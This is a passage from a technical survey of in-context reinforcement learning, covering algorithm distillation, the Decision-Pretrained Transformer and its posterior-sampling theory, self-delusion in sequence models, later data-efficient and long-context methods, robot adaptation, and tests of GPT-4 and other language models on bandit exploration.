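In the replies, one commenter accepts that a simple rule might explain the results but thinks the model may also have distilled some of the algorithm, and expects broader experiments to settle the matter. Another objects that the model has to navigate using images in Watermaze. A third reply estimates that the Watermaze context held only one or two episodes, and repeats that the goal never moves between episodes.

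A third commenter finds the result unsurprising, arguing that generative models can already imitate agents that pursue goals and so should be able to imitate a crude learning agent. On this view, even a clear success would show little new about what such models can do.

Commenters in the thread also discuss whether the method could matter in practice. One sceptic points out that a model can learn only from what its context holds. A few episodes are enough when one success reveals the answer, but in a large environment with much randomness, the model would need many observations to estimate the odds. In a later exchange, after context lengths had grown, the sceptic still expected the benefits to be tiny compared with ordinary training.

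Marks's rule explains the Dark Room results well. It fits the bandit less directly, because a bandit has no places to return to, but "keep pulling the arm that gave a reward" would be a similar rule. His account is therefore a set of simple rules, one for each environment, which is possible because each model was trained separately.

### The Decision-Pretrained Transformer

The Decision-Pretrained Transformer, or DPT, takes a different approach, which builds in task recognition. Lee, Xie and colleagues introduced it in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. Algorithm distillation trains a model to predict what a learner did next, whereas DPT trains a model to predict the best action. Each training example takes three steps to make:

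1. A program picks a task at random and collects a set of interactions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The actions can be random.
2. It picks another state from the same task, called the query state, and finds the optimal action there.
3. The transformer reads the query state and the interactions, and predicts the optimal action.

The loss covers the predictions made after each interaction, so the model learns to predict from little evidence as well as from a lot. The optimal action is used only as the training target and is never added to the context.

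On a new task, the set of interactions starts empty. The model gives a probability for each action, and the program samples an action from these probabilities. After each episode, the program adds the new interactions to the set. If the model works from a fixed set of records instead, the program picks the most probable action.

### A two-arm example

Suppose a bandit has two arms. One pays with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and each is equally likely to be the better one. The agent pulls arm 1 and wins. By Bayes' rule, the probability that arm 1 is better is now:

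(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Among training examples with this history, the correct answer is therefore arm 1 in 80% of cases and arm 2 in 20%. The average loss is 0.50 if the model gives arm 1 a probability of 0.8, compared with 0.69 for 0.5 and 0.93 for 0.99. Training therefore pushes the model towards 0.8, and the model chooses arm 1 with that probability when it acts.

| Results so far | Probability of choosing arm 1 |
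|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Arm 1 pays | 0.80 |
| Arm 1 pays, then fails | 0.50 |
| Arm 1 pays twice | 0.94 |
| Arm 1 pays, then arm 2 fails | 0.94 |

This is posterior sampling, which means drawing a hypothesis about the task in proportion to its probability given the data, then taking the actions that would be best if it were true. The model explores, without being trained to, because its prediction of the best action is still uncertain, and it stops as the evidence builds up.

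A model distilled from UCB would instead pull arm 2 after the first win, because UCB tries every arm at least once.

Posterior sampling is a good way to explore, but not always the best one. In this example, both arms are equally informative, because a win on one means the same as a loss on the other. The agent therefore gains nothing by trying arm 2. Choosing arm 1 on the next pull would give an average reward of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, compared with about 0.61 for posterior sampling.

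The loss is larger when an action is useful only for the information it gives. In the 2016 experiment by Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, the eleventh arm gave little reward but showed which of the other ten gave the most. Because it was never the best arm, it would never be the correct answer in DPT's training data, and a well-trained DPT would not pull it. The 2016 network learned by maximising its total reward, and it did pull the eleventh arm.

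### When DPT equals posterior sampling

Lee, Xie and colleagues prove that a version of DPT produces exactly the same behaviour as posterior sampling. They make these assumptions:

- The network matches the probabilities in its training distribution perfectly.
- The training data cover every situation the model can meet.
- The actions in the recorded interactions depend only on what the record already contains, and not on hidden knowledge of the task. Lee, Xie and colleagues call such data compliant. Random actions qualify, and so do those of an ordinary learning algorithm.

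For tasks with more than one step, the proof also requires the model to receive the states and actions of the current episode as an input separate from the earlier interactions. During training, the actions in this input are optimal.

Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a long corridor and the goal is at one end, but the agent doesn't know which. Without the extra input, the model chooses left or right with equal probability at every step and wanders back and forth. With it, a first step to the right looks like the first step of an optimal agent whose goal is on the right, so the model keeps going to that end. If it finds nothing there, the program adds the episode to the interactions and clears the extra input, and the model goes left in the next episode. The experiments left out this input, a simplification that Lee, Xie and colleagues describe as a convenient approximation.

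*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes the behaviour as three implicit steps: the model assigns probabilities to the possible tasks, samples one, and follows the best policy for it. The theorem shows only that the model acts as if it took these steps. The network could produce the same actions without representing a list of tasks.

The equivalence lets Lee, Xie and colleagues apply existing guarantees about regret, the total return an agent loses by not acting optimally from the start. For tasks with a limited number of states and actions, the bound on regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. But the bound also grows with how much more common a task is in testing than in training, so it guarantees nothing for a task that never occurs in training.

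### Results on bandits

Lee, Xie and colleagues trained DPT on bandits with five arms. Each arm's average reward was a random number between 0 and 1, and individual rewards varied around it with a standard deviation of 0.3. Given a fixed set of records, DPT chose about as well as Thompson sampling and clearly better than a rule that picks the arm with the highest average in those records. When it had to explore from scratch, it matched both UCB and Thompson sampling.

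The model's performance also held up when rewards were noisier or less noisy than in training, and when the arms gave rewards of either 1 or 0 instead of continuous values. These tests go a little beyond recognising familiar tasks, but a higher reward still meant a better arm, so they don't test a change of goal.

In another experiment, DPT did better than the algorithm that produced its data. Each of the ten arms had an average reward that depended on two hidden features, which stayed the same in every task, so a win on one arm was evidence about similar arms. The recorded interactions came from a form of Thompson sampling that ignored this connection. DPT learned to use it and performed nearly as well as LinUCB, a version of UCB that receives the features in advance. A perfect imitation of the recorded algorithm would have treated the arms as unrelated, but DPT could improve on its data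 because its training answers came from the true task.

### Results on navigation

The Dark Room in these experiments has 10 × 10 cells, and each episode lasts 100 steps. Lee, Xie and colleagues trained DPT on 80 goal positions and tested it on the other 20. When given an expert's record, DPT was close to optimal. When given 100 steps of random movement that had earned an average return of 1.1, it achieved 61.5. A perfect agent starting in the corner would average about 91 over all 100 goals. DPT went straight to the goal if the record contained a step onto it, but random movement often misses the goal completely, which probably accounts for much of the shortfall.

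Posterior sampling over the 80 training goals can't explain success on the other 20, because it would give those 20 a probability of zero. The network must have generalised, perhaps by learning to walk to whichever cell gave a reward. That is Marks's simple rule, which covers more than a memorised list of tasks but is still far from a general learning algorithm.

The same experiment helps to separate task recognition from imitated improvement. Algorithm distillation did well when its context came from an expert, but did worse than DPT when the context came from random movement. Lee, Xie and colleagues explain that algorithm distillation is trained to produce a better policy than the one in its context, not necessarily the best one. Random movement can reveal the goal despite being a poor policy, so it should produce this difference if DPT recognises the task and algorithm distillation imitates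 improvement.

One weakness of the comparison is that both models had a context of 100 steps, which is one episode. Laskin and colleagues had found that algorithm distillation needs a context of two to four episodes to learn a nearly optimal policy, so the short context may also have contributed to DPT's faster learning when the models explored for themselves.

Two further tests changed something other than the goal's position:

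- **Scrambled controls.** The goal stayed in one corner, but the five actions had their effects shuffled, so that "left" might move the agent up. On 20 arrangements absent from training, DPT worked out the controls from 100 recorded steps and matched the optimal policy every time.
- **Coloured boxes.** In Miniworld, a three-dimensional room, the agent sees small images and has to find which of four coloured boxes gives a reward. DPT learned faster than algorithm distillation and RL². But there are only four tasks, all of them in the training data, so this result requires nothing more than recognition.

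### The need for optimal answers

DPT doesn't need learning histories, but it does need the optimal action for each training example. That action is easy to find on a grid with a known goal, but difficult to find in most practical problems.

Lee, Xie and colleagues therefore tried a substitute for the optimal answers. They used PPO to train a separate agent on each of the 80 training tasks for 1,000 episodes, then took the interactions from the agents' records and the answers from their trained policies. DPT did about as well as it had with optimal answers, and still better than algorithm distillation trained on the same records. When they combined the PPO answers with random interactions, performance was only slightly worse in some tests.

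This relaxes the requirement but doesn't remove it, because each training task still needs an agent that can solve it. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) consider the demands of both methods too strict for practical use. Their paper, *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, proposes training only on mediocre records, with more weight on the better actions.

### What this kind of training recovers

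*Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2023) places both methods in one framework. A context algorithm produces the histories that the model takes as input, and an expert algorithm supplies the actions that the model learns to predict. The expert may use information that the history doesn't contain. With enough data and a suitable network, the model learns the expert's average behaviour over all the tasks that could have produced the history.

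In algorithm distillation, the context algorithm and the expert algorithm are the same. If the history is complete, there is nothing to average over, and the model learns the source algorithm. A poor source algorithm therefore produces a poor model, however many histories the model trains on. In DPT, the expert knows the task. Averaging its choices over the possible tasks gives posterior sampling, and the context algorithm doesn't have to be good.

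Lin and colleagues also prove how close the model's total reward comes to that of the algorithm it is meant to learn. For histories of T steps with rewards between −1 and 1:

reward gap ≤ c T² √R × (√(log(N T/δ) / n) + √ε)

Here n is the number of training histories, N measures the variety of behaviours the network can represent, and ε measures how far the best setting of the network falls short of the target. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ, and c is a constant.

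R measures the mismatch between the training data and the algorithm the model should learn. The model trains on histories from the context algorithm, but when it acts, it sees histories produced by its own actions. For each step in a history that the target algorithm would produce, the probability that the target algorithm gives to the action is divided by the probability that the context algorithm gives to it. R is the product of these ratios, averaged over many such histories.

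For algorithm distillation with complete histories, every ratio is 1, so R is 1 and has no effect. For DPT, R can be very large. Suppose the context algorithm picks between two arms at random, while the target algorithm is deterministic. Each step contributes a factor of 1 / 0.5 = 2, so R is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 after ten pulls. Keeping the first part of the bound the same would then take 1,024 times as many histories. After 100 pulls, R is about 10³⁰.

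The bound is therefore too pessimistic to explain why DPT learned well from random interactions. It does suggest that DPT is likely to perform poorly when its own behaviour leads to histories that the training data almost never contain. Better context data can reduce the amount of training DPT needs, but they don't change the algorithm it is trained to learn.

The guarantee covers average performance on tasks from the training distribution. A simple rule that makes the same predictions as the full algorithm on those tasks also satisfies it, so the guarantee can't rule out Marks's explanation.

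### Which algorithms a transformer can carry out

Lin and colleagues also show that transformers can approximate three well-known algorithms, using a slightly modified form of attention:

- **LinUCB**, for bandits where each arm has known features and the average reward is a weighted sum of them. The algorithm estimates the weights from past results and adds a bonus for arms it knows little about. The transformer approximates the estimate by gradient descent, with successive layers performing successive steps. The number of layers grows roughly with the square root of the number of pulls.
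- **Thompson sampling**, for bandits of the same kind.
- **UCB-VI**, for tasks with a limited number of states. It estimates the effect of each action from counts, adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, and works out values backwards from the end of the episode.

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. They also require much larger models than those used in the experiments. For episodes of H steps, the UCB-VI construction uses 2H + 8 layers and vectors whose length is proportional to H × S² × A, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. For the original Dark Room, with 20 steps, 81 cells and 5 actions, that means 48 layers and vectors of about 656,000 numbers, ignoring a constant factor. Laskin and colleagues used four layers and vectors of 64 numbers. Their model was therefore too small to use this construction, though a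 more compact one may exist.

*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) comes closer to showing that a transformer can learn a general rule. Liang and Lai study SARSA, a temporal-difference method that estimates the value of each action under the current policy. A single simplified attention layer takes in a short stretch of experience and the current value estimates, and outputs updated estimates. They prove that training the layer to match SARSA's updates leads to the correct weights if training starts close enough to them and the tasks are varied enough. The trained layer followed SARSA closely on new, randomly generated tasks and reached high returns.

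However, this set-up gives the model a lot of help, because it is trained to predict the update itself and an ordinary program turns the value estimates into actions. Algorithm distillation trains the model to predict only actions, which it can often do without learning the update behind them.

### When a model takes its own actions as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes an error called self-delusion, which sequence models can make when they act. Experts know the task, so their actions reveal something about it, and a model that learns to predict experts learns to use actions as evidence. The model's own actions reveal nothing about the task, but it may still treat them as evidence.

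The two-arm bandit shows how serious this problem can be. Suppose the training histories come from experts who know which arm is better and pull it 90% of the time. The model, now acting alone, happens to choose arm 1 and keeps losing. Each loss divides the odds that arm 1 is the better arm by four. But each pull of arm 1 also looks like an expert's choice, which multiplies those odds by nine. Each losing pull therefore multiplies the odds in favour of arm 1 by 9/4 = 2.25.

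| Losses on arm 1 | Probability that arm 1 is better, from the results alone | Probability if the pulls also count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.92 |

The model becomes more confident in arm 1 each time it pulls that arm and loses. This inference would be correct if a recorded expert had chosen the pulls, because an expert would keep pulling a losing arm only with good reason to think it better. More training data of the same kind would not help, because the model already predicts the experts perfectly.

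Self-delusion may have contributed to the failure of expert distillation in the Dark Room. In expert records, an agent that heads for a cell knows that the goal is there, so a model that heads for the wrong cell may treat its own path as evidence that the goal is there. Expert data also lacks exploration and failed episodes, which would keep returns flat too, so the returns can't show which cause matters most.

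Ortega and colleagues' solution is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. The model should update its view of the task only on what happens after an action, not on having chosen it. One way to train this is to let the learner act while a teacher supplies the action an expert would have taken. The loss is calculated using the teacher's action, but only the learner's action goes into the history.

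DPT separates the answer from the history in a similar way. With compliant data, the recorded actions contain no hidden knowledge of the task, so training should not teach the model to use them as evidence. The theoretical version has an extra input that deliberately treats the model's actions as an expert's, but only within a single episode. This keeps the agent moving towards one possible goal, and the program clears the input after each episode so that the mistake does not carry over.

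Lee, Xie and colleagues also trained a version of DPT on records with extra examples of the best action, which breaks the compliance condition. This model gave more weight to actions that appeared often, which worked well when the test records also came partly from an expert. If it had to explore from scratch, it might mistake its own repeated choices for an expert's.

Algorithm distillation is only partly protected. A source algorithm chooses its actions from its own experience, so if the context contains all of that experience, the actions reveal nothing more about the task. But the context usually holds only the last few episodes. In the experiments with 100 parallel copies of an agent, each record also left out what the other 99 copies had found. A recorded agent could therefore head towards the goal before its own record contained any reward there, and a model could learn to use the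 direction of travel as a clue. Returns still rose in all four environments, so any effect was too weak to stop the model from learning, but Laskin and colleagues did not measure it.

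## 2023–2026: cheaper training data, longer histories and more varied tasks

Algorithm distillation requires a lot of training data and a long context. It needs a complete training run for every training task, and Zisman and colleagues count more than 1,000 runs for the original method. Its context must also span several episodes. Each step adds an observation, an action and a reward, so four 20-step Dark Room episodes take 4 × 20 × 3 = 240 tokens, while four 1,000-step episodes take 12,000. Self-attention compares tokens in pairs, so a context 50 times as long requires 2,500 times as many comparisons.

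From 2023, researchers tried to make training data easier to produce, use longer histories and train on more varied tasks. When they report that a model generalises, they may mean that it can handle a new goal, such as a target in a different cell of the Dark Room; new dynamics or a new set of actions, as when the buttons do different things; or a new domain, such as a robot arm after training on grids. Most of the evidence concerns new goals.

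### Histories made from noise

Zisman and colleagues replaced real learning histories with artificial ones. They start with a demonstrator, a policy that can already do the task. At each step, the program takes a random action with probability ε and the demonstrator's action otherwise. The value of ε starts at 1, falls slightly after every action, and is 0 for the last tenth of the data. The result looks like the record of an agent that progressed from random actions to mastery.

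With five possible actions, a random choice matches the demonstrator's a fifth of the time. When ε is 0.5, the demonstrator's action therefore appears in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60% of the steps.

A transformer trained on these records improved from episode to episode on new goals in Dark Room, Dark Key-to-Door and Watermaze. The records contain no learning algorithm to distil, because the demonstrator never responds to rewards. The model can still learn to use rewards, because they reveal the goal, which helps it predict the demonstrator's moves. In the dispute over what such models learn, rising returns on tasks like these are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the update rule of a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

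In another experiment, Zisman and colleagues stopped lowering ε before it reached zero, so that even the best behaviour in the data reached only 40% or 50% of the optimal return.

| Environment | Best policy in the data | Model on new goals |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | 6.36 | 14.08 |
| Dark Key-to-Door | 1.00 | 1.74 |
| Watermaze | 0.52 | 0.92 |

The gain may arise because the remaining errors are random, while the demonstrator's intended moves are consistent. A model that favours its most probable action would then avoid many of the errors.

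Performance suffers if the demonstrator is too poor. In Dark Key-to-Door, a model trained on data at 30% of the optimal return still beat its demonstrator but struggled to find the door. A model trained on data at 15% learned only to collect the key. Zisman and colleagues suggest that the data contained too few examples of reaching the door.

The speed of the artificial improvement also matters. With the total amount of data held constant, 2,000 episodes per goal worked better than 200, 4,000 or 10,000. Zisman and colleagues think a fast schedule leaves too little exploration in the data, while a slow one makes the improvement hard to detect. Slow schedules may also have done worse because the test lasted only 1,000 episodes. In that time, a model that faithfully copied a 10,000-episode schedule would get through only a tenth of it.

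The method still requires a demonstrator for each training task. On the grids, a short program given the goal's location can move the agent straight to it. For Watermaze, Zisman and colleagues had to train agents with PPO first.

### A teacher that searches

Random noise makes an agent wander, which doesn't show a model how to search well. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) designed a teacher to demonstrate good search. It looks for the hidden goal until it receives its first reward, then switches to an expert that exploits what the search found. In tasks with a hidden speed limit, it switches at the first penalty.

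The teacher bases its decisions only on information the student will also have. This avoids the self-delusion that can arise when demonstrators know where the goal is, as Zisman and colleagues' demonstrators did on the grids.

Their tasks also set a budget for costs, such as those for touching hazards. In earlier tests, models distilled from the histories of a standard safe-learning algorithm earned returns below zero with two running robots and rarely reached the goal with a simulated car. With histories from the new teacher, the robots' returns averaged 207 and 351 over the last three episodes. The car reached its goal 49% of the time, but a simpler vehicle did so only 17% of the time.

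In the grid and driving tasks, the training goals were mostly near the centre and the test goals mostly near the edges. This makes the new goals harder than in a random split, where every test goal has training goals all around it. The robot tests also used new speed limits.

Kwon and colleagues gave the teacher a different budget for each history, so that the student could learn how behaviour should change when less of the budget remains. This nearly doubled the student's success rate in the two driving tasks compared with a single fixed budget.

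They also tried correcting the student as it acts. An extra output predicts the immediate cost of each action, and the program multiplies the action's probability by exp(−λ × predicted cost), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If λ is 2 and two equally likely actions have predicted costs of 0 and 1, the costly action's probability falls from 50% to about 12%. The program raises λ after an episode that exceeds the cost budget and lowers it after one that stays below. The corrected model had a lower average cost than the ordinary one in all five environments, but its final return was 5% to 18% lower in four of them.

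This approach does not require learning histories, but someone has to design a search method, an expert and a rule for switching between them for each environment.

### Learning from mediocre records

A company may have plenty of records of ordinary behaviour but no learning histories and no expert. Dong and colleagues train on such records by giving more weight to the better actions. Their Decision Importance Transformer multiplies the loss for each recorded action by

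weight = exp(advantage / η)

where η controls how strongly the weights differ. In their experiments η is 1. Suppose the good action in some state has an advantage of 1 and appears in 30% of the records, while the bad one has an advantage of −1 and appears in 70%. The weights are 2.72 and 0.37, so the model learns to choose the good action with probability 0.3 × 2.72 / (0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7 × 0.37), or about 76%.

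Estimating the advantages is the hard part, because there may be only a few trajectories for each task and the data don't show which trajectories share a task. Dong and colleagues therefore train two more transformers to estimate state values and action values in context. At each step, their input is the earlier part of the same trajectory, together with the returns that followed each state.

They tested the method on 20 new goals in the 10 × 10 Dark Room used for the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT). Rewards in the training data were less than 30% of the optimal reward. The model started below algorithm distillation and DPT but overtook both within 40 episodes. The same model without the weights did poorly. The method also beat algorithm distillation on new target positions for a robot hand and new target speeds for HalfCheetah. DPT's optimal answers gave it a larger advantage on the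 robot hand.

Dong and colleagues made the Dark Room data by mixing random actions with optimal ones, so the data were poor on average but always included good actions to imitate. They think it very unlikely that the method could find near-optimal actions from purely random data.

### Learning values and planning ahead

Weighted imitation still trains a model to predict recorded actions. Two lines of work from 2025 changed the objective itself.

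*Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL* (2025) adds value learning. The transformer still reads a history that spans several episodes, but it learns which actions lead to high returns, not just which ones the recorded agents took. It can therefore prefer a rare action that worked well, even if the recorded agents never improved. On average, this outperformed algorithm distillation on grid tasks and simulated robots. Learning values from a fixed dataset brings back the risk of overestimating them, and making the estimates pessimistic helped in most tests.

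Son, Lee and Kim added planning. Their transformer predicts the next observation and reward as well as the next action. Before acting, it simulates the results of several candidate actions and picks the most promising one. The Trajectory Transformer plans similarly, but Son, Lee and Kim's model infers from its context how a new task works.

A model that only imitates the recorded learners improves as gradually as they did, whereas one that plans can return directly to a goal it has found once, because it can predict a reward there. Son and colleagues report that planning reached high returns with fewer interactions than imitation in variants of the Dark Room and on robot-arm tasks. The advantage depends on accurate predictions, and planning takes more computation per action. These tests again mainly involve new goals.

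### Compressing old history

Ma and colleagues tackled the cost of long contexts with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation, or RAD. One transformer chooses the actions, and another compresses old experience into a fixed number of latent tokens, which are vectors whose contents the network learns for itself. In the Dark Room, it works as follows:

1. The model stores recent steps in full until it has 25 of them, or 75 tokens.
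2. The compressor reads these steps and the existing summary, and produces 15 new latent tokens.
3. A learned gate blends the new tokens with the old summary.
4. The program keeps the last five steps in full, discards the others and continues.

Leaving out a small learned correction, the blend is:

new summary = (1 − g) × old summary + g × candidate

The network sets the gate g, which is between 0 and 1, separately for each number. If the old value is 4, the candidate is 8 and g is 0.25, the new value is 5. The gate lets the model keep an important fact, such as the goal's position, through many updates.

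The compressor first trains with another network, which learns to reconstruct the original steps from the latent tokens. The whole system then trains to predict the source algorithm's actions. The Dark Room model never reads more than 90 tokens (15 + 75), however long the agent has been acting.

| Environment | Context, algorithm distillation | Context, RAD | RAD's computation per action |
|---|---|---|---|
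| Dark Room | 240 tokens | 90 tokens | 19% of algorithm distillation's |
| Dark Key-to-Door | 300 tokens | 216 tokens | 42% |
| Robot arm | 1,200 tokens | 300 tokens | 7% |

RAD earned higher returns than algorithm distillation in both grid environments and generally matched it on the robot-arm tasks. DPT did better than either in Dark Key-to-Door, but it learned from optimal actions.

A bandit experiment tested the memory more directly. The agent pulled arms 50 times, went through a series of meaningless steps, then pulled arms 50 more times. In all the training records, this series was 50 steps long. After a delay of that length, algorithm distillation with a 50-step window had lost its earlier results and had to explore again. A 300-step window solved this problem, and so did RAD.

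When Ma and colleagues lengthened the delay to 200 steps, RAD still matched UCB, but the model with the long window did much worse. All 50 + 200 + 50 steps still fitted into that window, so the model had the information it needed but probably couldn't use it in a sequence longer than those it had trained on.

RAD is slower to train. In the bandit experiment, it took about 60,000 updates to reach its best performance, while the long-window model overtook the short-window one after 25,000 to 30,000. Ma and colleagues also name training stability as a key limitation. Their longest episodes had 100 steps, so they have not shown that the summary would preserve the relevant information across several episodes of 1,000 steps.

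### How much context a learner needs

Zhao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, work out the smallest context for one part of reinforcement learning, which is estimating the value of a fixed policy. Let r be the list of average rewards observed in each state, and P the table of observed probabilities of moving from one state to another. If all the values start at zero, then after L rounds of temporal-difference updates on the whole record, they are:

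v = r + γPr + γ²P²r + … + γᴸ⁻¹Pᴸ⁻¹r

Each term is a list with one number per state. The context has to preserve these lists, but many may be combinations of the others. For example, if every state gives the same reward, all the lists are multiples of the first, so one token is enough.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the minimum number of tokens equals the number of lists that are not combinations of the others. That minimum can't exceed the number of states or the number of updates, however many steps the agent has recorded. In one example with 2,000 recorded steps, 24 states and 30 updates, 12 tokens were enough. They took up 2.5 kilobytes, compared with 383 kilobytes for keeping every step.

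The lowest error achievable with a context of m tokens is roughly proportional to γ^m once m is large enough. With γ = 0.9, γ^m is 0.12 for 20 tokens and 0.015 for 40.

The theory gives some reason to expect that a short summary can replace a long history. It doesn't cover exploration or choosing actions, and it assumes that the record includes every state. A summary that is enough to evaluate one policy may leave out information needed to find a better one.

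### New rules and new controls

The Dark Room can't test whether a model can adapt to new rules, because its rules never change. XLand-100B, a dataset released in 2024, was a large step towards such a test. It contains complete learning histories for nearly 30,000 tasks in a grid world where both the goals and the rules vary. For example, putting two objects next to each other may turn them into a third that the agent needs. The dataset covers 100 billion steps and took about 50,000 GPU-hours to collect.

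Its creators trained algorithm distillation and DPT on the data, and both methods struggled with new and varied tasks. Returning to wherever a reward appeared is not enough in this environment, since the agent may have to discover which objects to combine. The result fits Sam Marks's suspicion that simple rules explain the success in the Dark Room, but doesn't prove him right, because larger models or longer contexts might do better.

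An ordinary model has one output for each action, so it can't use a sixth action after training with five. A 2023 method called Headless-AD represents each action by a random vector. The model outputs a vector, and the program picks the action whose vector is most similar. This let models work with new sets of actions, but only in bandits and small grid worlds. DPT had already handled scrambled controls in the Dark Room, where the number of actions stayed the same.

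Rules can also change while the agent is acting. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* warns that histories from unchanging tasks may teach a model to keep relying on whatever once earned high returns. If the goal moved after 100 episodes, such a model might keep visiting the old cell. The survey recommends that researchers who filter learning histories keep the steps that show when old experience stopped being valid, even if those steps earned little reward.

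### The online alternative: AdA and AMAGO

Training by interaction, as in RL², has produced stronger evidence of adaptation to new rules. In 2023, DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train an agent called AdA in a three-dimensional world with a vast number of automatically generated tasks, which varied in layout, goals and the rules for how objects interact. AdA uses a transformer with a long memory, and DeepMind prioritised training tasks at the edge of its ability. With its weights fixed, AdA explored unfamiliar tasks, worked out their rules and improved over a few attempts, about as quickly as human players.

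AMAGO, also from 2023, makes this kind of training more efficient by reusing experience from earlier versions of the agent, which RL² discards after each update. It trains a transformer on long sequences and, as Ma and colleagues note, relies on a long context as its memory. The training program can also relabel a failed attempt with a goal the agent did reach, much as upside-down reinforcement learning does with returns.

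Like RL², these agents can discover ways of exploring that no recorded learner used, but they need a fast simulator throughout training. AdA trained on far more varied tasks and with much more computation than most distilled models, so its greater breadth doesn't show that online training is the better method.

### Several domains in one model

Vintix, a 300-million-parameter model from 2025, applied algorithm distillation to 87 tasks from four domains: simulated walking robots, a robot arm, pairs of robot hands and an industrial control problem. Its training histories came from trained demonstrators with noise that was gradually removed, as in the work of Zisman and colleagues. On its training tasks, Vintix improved towards the demonstrators' level as it gathered experience in its context. It also coped with some changes to the physics of familiar tasks, but had limited ability to learn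 entirely new ones.

One network can therefore learn in context in several domains if its training data covers all of them. The new tasks in this test came from the same four domains as the training data, so the test does not show whether the network can learn in a domain absent from training.

### Robots that adapt without retraining

*VLRLA* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds algorithm distillation to existing vision-language-action models. The main version leaves the robot model π0.5 unchanged and trains a connecting network with a memory of past observations, actions and rewards. This network adjusts the signals that pass from the part of π0.5 that reads images and instructions to the part that produces movements.

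Shi and colleagues built learning histories in three ways:

- **Simulation.** They recorded a robot model at successive stages of reinforcement learning.
- **Human correction.** They let the robot work alone, then had a person control the first third of each episode, then two-thirds, and finally all of it. In this order, the records show steady improvement.
- **Relabelling.** They turned a success under one instruction into a failure under another. Placing an object on the green plate, for example, is a failure if the target was the yellow one.

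In simulation, Shi and colleagues collected histories on six two-armed tasks and tested the model on those and six others. The table gives average success rates as percentages. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the weights. RoboTTT is another method that adapts to past experience; they reimplemented it and ran it without rewards.

| Tasks | Original π0.5 | GRPO | RoboTTT | VLRLA |
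|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six in the histories | 48.6 | 59.2 | 57.8 | 66.2 |
| Six others | 53.3 | 60.8 | 58.6 | 60.6 |

On the six other tasks, VLRLA gained 7.3 points over the original model, but the gain may not all come from trial and error. RoboTTT had no rewards to learn from and still gained 5.3 points. With 128 trials per task, the two-point difference between them could easily be due to chance. The six tasks were also not very different from the training tasks. For example, one was to place an object to the right of another, and the training tasks included placing it to the left.

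Further simulations give clearer evidence that the model uses its context. The success rate of a simpler version of the model kept rising as new episodes entered its memory, but it rose only once and then stayed flat when Shi and colleagues repeatedly gave the model the history of its first episode instead.

A real robot that placed fruit in a bowl or on a plate succeeded 19 out of 45 times in the first episode and 28 in the fourth, with the model's weights fixed. The original model succeeded 21 times. The adapted model also did better than the original with a pepper and a pot that were not in the training data.

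In the last test, the robot had to put a power adapter on "the plate" when there were two plates, and only the reward revealed which one was correct. Its success rate rose quickly after the first episode. The robot used feedback from one episode in the next, but it had to distinguish only two possibilities, and its training histories covered both.

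## 2024–2026: trial-and-error learning in the context of language models

The models described so far learned to improve in context by practising on related tasks or by imitating records of improvement. Ordinary language models learn mainly from text, but since 2024 researchers have tested whether they can also improve when a program puts their past attempts and rewards in the prompt. The weights stay fixed, and the rewards appear only while the model is in use, unlike the quality labels that some developers add to training text.

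A careful test of whether a model learns from reward compares its scores under true rewards with its scores under random rewards, under no rewards, and over the same number of independent attempts. Rising scores alone are not enough, because fifty attempts will often include a good one by luck, and seeing earlier attempts may help even without rewards.

### Bandits described in words

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested three models from 2023 on bandit problems: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In the main problem, one of five buttons gives a reward with probability 0.6 and the other four with probability 0.4. The model has 100 presses, and before each one it reads a description of the problem and the results so far.

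They varied five features of the prompt, which gave 32 designs:

- The story is about pressing buttons or choosing advertisements.
- The prompt may include a hint to balance exploring against using the best option found.
- The history is a list of every press or a summary with each button's number of presses and average reward.
- The model names one button or gives a probability for each.
- The model reasons step by step or only answers.

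The table shows how often each method abandoned the best button, meaning that it never pressed that button in the second half of a run. Each GPT-4 figure comes from only ten runs, so a single run changes it by 10 percentage points.

| Method | Runs that abandoned the best button |
|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1% |
| UCB | 2% |
| Always the highest average so far | 48% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% |
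| GPT-4, hint only | 70% |
| GPT-4, summary only | 60% |
| GPT-4, step-by-step reasoning only | 50% |
| GPT-4, all three | 30% |
| GPT-4, all three and a second reminder to reason | 0% |

The third row shows a greedy rule that tries each button once and then always presses the one with the highest average reward. If the best button fails on its first press and another button gives a reward, the best button's average is 0 and the other's can never fall that low, so the rule never presses the best button again. This alone happens in 0.4 × (1 − 0.6⁴), or about 35%, of runs. With its basic prompt, GPT-4 abandoned the best button about as often as this rule.

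With two other designs, GPT-4 never abandoned the best button, but it pressed all five about equally often and so made little use of what it had found. Only the design in the last row avoided both failures. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse than GPT-4.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues then tested the successful design in 40 runs of 200 presses. The model abandoned the best button in 3% of runs, compared with 12% when the prompt listed every press instead of summarising them. But its median reward was lower than with the full list or under the greedy rule. The researchers argue that rewards over so few presses are too noisy to compare, and that abandoning the best button reduces reward more in longer runs. They cite a 500-press test in which the model, given the basic prompt, abandoned the best button in over 60% of runs and earned much less than UCB.

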